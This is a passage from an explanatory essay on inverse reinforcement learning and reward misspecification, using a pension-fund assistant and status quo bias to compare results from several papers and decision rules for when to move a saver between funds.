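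| Assumed planner | Learner finds the right best policies if | Learner ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The planner is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the planner is right |
| Noisy-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

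A learner that assumes a noisy-rational planner can therefore still rank the options correctly when the status quo effect is too weak to change which one the person usually picks. If *d* is −0.5 and *k* is an error of 0.4, a person who starts with A still moves to B about 52% of the time, and the learner correctly infers that B is better. If *k* is 1.5, the person stays with A 73% of the time, and the learner wrongly infers that A is better.

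A developer who doesn't know people's preferences in advance can't rely on this. By Skalse and Abate's stricter standard, a planner is robust only if it works for every reward the person might have. Any fixed *k* will outweigh some people's preference between two options, so the planner is not robust to any status quo effect.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces these yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The paper shows that under any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisy-rational one, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical behaviour. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can therefore lead the learner to the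 wrong reward.

When a person is nearly indifferent between two options, a small error in the record of their choices can reverse the ranking the learner infers. Someone for whom A is 0.01 units better than B chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone for whom it is 0.01 units worse chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough. The distance ignores the scale of the reward, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible error, though bad advice would leave the person only 0.01 units worse off.

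That small loss is reassuring only if people's choices reflect how much they care. Someone who barely looks at two funds may choose between them almost at random, even if the difference matters a great deal to them.

Slightly wrong parameters can also do a lot of damage. One such parameter is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to rewards one step later. A 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate proves that however small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned and true rewards can reach about 0.5, which they call very large. The same is true of a slightly wrong model of where actions lead. In 2022, they had expected that a learner with a nearly correct discount factor would learn a nearly correct reward.

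Reward shaping explains the result for discount factors. Its bonuses and charges cancel only if the learner uses the person's own discount factor. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the real figure is 0.98, a term of size 0.01Φ(*s'*) remains, where Φ(*s'*) is the bonus for the next state. The person's behaviour places no limit on the size of Φ, and where it is 1,000, the remaining term is 10 units. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so 0.01 would be a small error.

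### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues also proved that a small error in the discount factor causes only a limited planner error, and hence a limited reward error under their conditions. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, which excludes reward shaping, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate say that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases.

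Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers. Doubling every reward increases this distance without changing which policy is best. A reward function with very small values is also close to its negative, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

The more things a learner's reward function can depend on, the more relevant Skalse and Abate's results are. A pension assistant that has to estimate a single number, given its plausible range, is in a similar position to Hong and colleagues' learners, unlike a large neural network whose reward function can depend on almost anything.

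Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. The restriction suggested earlier for pensions was that a fund's value can't depend on whether the person already holds it. If the status quo effect is a genuine preference, this restriction excludes the true reward.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever have a perfect planner, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. They cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a learner can go catastrophically wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person was choosing between. This mistake could easily happen with inertia, because a saver who never noticed the other funds had only one option to choose from.

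### When the learner knows the bias exactly

Even a correct model of how a person plans may not be enough to recover their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose plans change as time passes, such as the hyperbolic discounters described earlier.

In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. A reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person who doesn't foresee changing their mind joins. Once they are a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. In the same way, a saver who plans every month to fill in the switching form the next month could stay in her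 fund for years.

An assistant might try to serve such a saver by learning her reward and then planning with a discount factor that doesn't make her change her mind. Skalse and Abate prove that her behaviour doesn't contain enough information for this. Even if the assistant knows exactly how she plans and has unlimited data, several rewards fit her behaviour, and they can have different best policies once the discounting changes. The result covers nearly every task that must end within a fixed number of steps. They leave to future work the case where the learner assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

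### Deciding whether to move someone

An assistant that can't tell whether *k* is an error or a preference may still have to choose a fund for someone. Let *q* be the probability that *k* is part of the reward. Moving the person from A to B gains 0.5 if *k* is an error and loses 1.0 if it is not, so the expected gain is

$$0.5\,(1-q) - 1.0\,q = 0.5 - 1.5\,q$$

The move pays only if *q* is below one third.

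This matches the earlier threshold for a mixture of preference and error, so *q* can also stand for the expected share of *k* that is preference. In general, the threshold is the advantage of B divided by *k*:

| Advantage of B over A | How often someone with A keeps it | Moving them pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% |

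The threshold also depends on the length of time considered. If the 1.5 is lost only once and the 0.5 is gained every year, the threshold rises to two thirds over two years.

This calculation assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same under both readings, which the choices can't confirm. If a unit lost under the preference reading mattered twice as much as a unit gained under the error reading, the threshold would fall from one third to one fifth. If it mattered half as much, the threshold would rise to one half. Converting the loss and the gain to money helps when the choices involve prices, as long as the person values money equally under both readings. The calculation also ignores any objection the person may have to being moved without being asked.

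The choices can't determine *q*, so the most promising source is evidence about why the person stays. The assistant might think there is a 60% chance that the cause is inattention and a 40% chance that it is attachment. If it assigns a 5% chance that staying through inattention reflects a preference and a 70% chance that staying through attachment does, *q* is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.31, and it should move the person. Raising the 70% to 80% makes *q* 0.35, and the assistant should then leave the person where they are. Reminders and shorter forms could help estimate the 60%, but the 5% and the 70% are partly normative assumptions.

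When an employer chooses for many people at once, *q* could be the share for whom *k* is a genuine preference. If *q* is 20%, moving everyone from A to B gains an average of 0.2 units per person. But one person in five loses 1.0 units, and the formula doesn't show that this is fair to them.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach avoids *q*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from all the rewards that fit the evidence. For each action, they find the reward under which it does worst, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. They do this because the evidence shows which rewards are possible but not how probable each one is.

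With two readings of *k*, staying in A loses at most 0.5, while moving to B could lose 1.0. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant should therefore keep the person in A, as it would if it took *q* to be above one third. If the assistant may choose at random, it should move the person with probability one third. The expected loss is then 0.33 under either reading, which is lower than the 0.5 that staying could lose, but few people would want their pension decided at random.

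Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their method with an imaginary person, Alice, who assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. Their algorithm estimates how much she prefers always keeping right to always keeping left, and the true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the value could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to twice as much.

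For the two funds, the same calculation puts the advantage of keeping A between −0.5 and 1.0. The midpoint, 0.25, could be wrong by at most 0.75. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the possible error is too large. But more choices between the funds would not narrow this range, so the assistant would need a different kind of evidence.

The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which readings the list includes. If one reading is that the person usually picks the worse option, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, then moving and staying could each lose 1.0, and the rule no longer favours either. Someone has to exclude such readings first, which requires a normative assumption. The rule then gives the remaining readings equal weight, however implausible some of them are.

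### Asking, trying and leaving things alone

Asking the person is most useful when the assistant is least sure what to do. If *q* is one third, moving and staying are equally good on average. With a reliable answer, the assistant would move the person only if *k* is an error, for an expected gain of 0.33 units. If *q* is 5%, the answer adds only 0.05 units, because the assistant would nearly always be right to move the person without asking.

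Real answers are less reliable, and a person may say "leave it" out of the same inertia. Suppose people ask to move half the time if *k* is an error but only 5% of the time if it is a preference. If *q*, the probability that *k* is a preference, starts at one third, a request to move would lower it to about 5%, while a request to stay would raise it only to 49%. A request to move is much stronger evidence because it goes against the inertia. If the person doesn't reply, the assistant learns very little, since inattentive and contented savers may both ignore the message.

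A three-month trial of B with a free return to A seems safer than a permanent move, but if the person stayed in B, that would not show that the move was right. B would be their current fund by then, and in the example someone with B keeps it 88% of the time under either reading. The assistant would have to ask for an active decision at the end of the trial, and preferably also ask how satisfied the person was with each fund.

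If people dislike giving up what they have, the trial isn't fully reversible either. Moving from A to B would leave the person 1.0 worse off overall, and moving back would leave them another 2.0 worse off, because they would give up a fund they had become attached to for a slightly worse one. A trial is a better idea when the inertia probably comes from a false belief about the alternative, which experience can correct.

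Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously. They suggest examining the learned reward, combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence, and using planning methods that account for the possibility that the reward is wrong. Some of the methods they cite penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, which builds a preference for the status quo into the agent.

Leaving things alone is sensible when a mistaken move would be harmful or hard to undo, but the person still loses an expected 0.5(1 − *q*) units by staying, which is 0.4 when *q* is 20%. An assistant that leaves everyone alone whenever it is unsure treats every status quo effect as a preference, which most hurts people who started with a bad default.
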